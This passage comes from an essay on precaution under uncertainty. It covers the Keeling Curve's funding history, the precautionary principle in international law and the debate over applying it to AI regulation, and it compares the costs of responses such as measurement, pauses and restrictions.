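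Congress then cut science budgets, and Keeling had to abandon the Antarctic measurements. Staff at Mauna Loa heard that their station would probably close. The CO2 programme there needed roughly $100,000 a year. The record has a gap in 1964, which the American Institute of Physics attributes to a broken instrument. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons* attributes it to budget cuts that temporarily shut the programme down. Both accounts credit Keeling's efforts with saving the programme.

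The science panel that advised President Johnson in 1965 recommended monitoring CO2 for at least several decades, but the monitoring received only minimal funding for a few years. The National Science Foundation wanted striking new results and told Keeling that it would not pay for "routine monitoring" indefinitely. At one stage his funders required him to make two discoveries a year from his CO2 record. In 1981 the Reagan administration planned to end the Department of Energy's support, but retreated after Representative Al Gore held a hearing.

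The Keeling Curve's fame has not secured its funding. In 2013 Keeling's son Ralph, who had taken over the record, still relied on grants meant for short projects, and a public appeal at first drew only a few small contributions, according to Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*. In July 2025, UNSW's *Mauna Loa Observatory captured the reality of climate change* reported that President Trump had decided to defund the observatory. Researchers wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) that the curve's iconic status can make it harder to fund. Environmental programmes usually cover one region or discipline, so few sponsors feel responsible for measuring the planet as a whole.

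The measurements showed that CO2 was accumulating, though many scientists had expected the sea to absorb it. They did not show how much warming would follow. Revelle had preferred surveys every ten years or so, but Scripps Institution of Oceanography points out that with so few readings, a sceptic could fairly have asked whether the rise was random or the instruments had changed. A continuous record makes both explanations much less plausible.

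All the later funding struggles were over about $200,000 a year, a tiny part of the Department of Energy's research budget, so governments can neglect a precaution even when it is very cheap. The reporting rules that Casper and colleagues want would at least not depend on one scientist's persistence. Scripps also found it safer to have several sponsors than to put one agency in charge, and it faced its most serious threat when agencies tried to consolidate all the measurements. METR has a similar weakness because it needs the companies' consent to access their best internal models.

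### The precautionary principle

International law has a rule for acting before proof. Under the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for delaying cost-effective measures to protect the environment. Small island states had argued for such a rule in the climate negotiations. Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, said in 1991 that they could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

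Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle already obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. The principle began in environmental law, but treaties and courts have since applied it to public health. Druzin and colleagues combine it with the right to life, which they say requires governments to protect people from private companies as well as from the state.

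In its weak form, the precautionary principle permits governments to act under uncertainty, which can protect them if another country challenges their rules under trade law. In its strong form, it requires them to act. To support the strong form, Druzin and colleagues cite an international tribunal that in 2011 linked precaution to a duty of care wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". They go further and would forbid companies to sell AI products before the companies fully understand the possible harms. They admit that shifting the burden of proof in this way lacks enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to shift it in a 2010 case about pulp mills.

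The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids too much. Every choice carries some risk, so a rule against taking risks would rule out "regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Releasing a powerful AI system might lead to disaster, but banning it might delay a cure for a disease, so the principle forbids both unless someone decides which danger to count.

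Sunstein still accepts precaution against potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, and he wants regulators to choose the cheapest effective measure. Druzin and colleagues use this "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" to support regulating AI, but someone must still decide which predicted catastrophes qualify. They stress that experts generally agree the risk of extinction is not zero. A nonzero risk is too low a bar, because Teller's worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere would also have met it. A country could satisfy the weak form of precaution with reporting rules alone.

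Dangers that nobody has thought of yet are another reason for caution. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses a case that Simon Grant and John Quiggin described in 2013, in which a regulator understands one option well but the other depends on unknowns. If most surprises are unpleasant, a calculation that includes only known risks will make the second option look too good. Suppose the second option is better by 10 when nothing unforeseen happens and worse by 90 when something does. The first option is then the better choice if the chance of a surprise is above 10 percent.

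Early estimates of risk have sometimes been too low and sometimes too high. The ozone hole was far worse than chemists expected, while the laboratory bacteria used in recombinant DNA research proved much safer than feared.

### Harm from acting on a false alarm

Precautions can also injure people. At the rates given earlier, about 200 to 400 of the Americans vaccinated against swine flu in 1976 developed Guillain-Barré syndrome. Fewer than 40 would have developed it without the vaccine, and the epidemic never came. Fear of overpopulation encouraged the sterilisations in India, which did far more harm.

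The possible responses differ in what they cost if the warning is false and in what people learn from them:

| Response | Past example | Cost if the warning is false | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Keeling's record | About $100,000 a year in the 1960s | Yes, and the data remain useful |
| Pause and review | The 1974 halt to some DNA experiments | Months of lost research | Mostly |
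| Restrict one use | The 1978 US ban on most CFC aerosols | The cost of substitutes | Yes, but companies have already paid to change |
| Intervene on people's bodies | Swine flu vaccination, sterilisation in India | Illness and lasting injury | Often not |

The last kind of response needs much better evidence than the first. In the earlier example, adding a harm of 5 for acting on a false alarm raised the threshold from 4.8 to 23 percent. Governments could still justify substantive action before full confirmation, as they did with the Montreal Protocol, though only after scientists had spent years testing the theory.

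A pause on AI is harder to place in the table than the 1974 pause on DNA experiments. It would be easy to lift, but lifting it would not help people who had died while a treatment was delayed. Supporters of a pause would have to count those deaths as harms of the pause, and opponents would have to show that the treatments depended on the systems it would stop.
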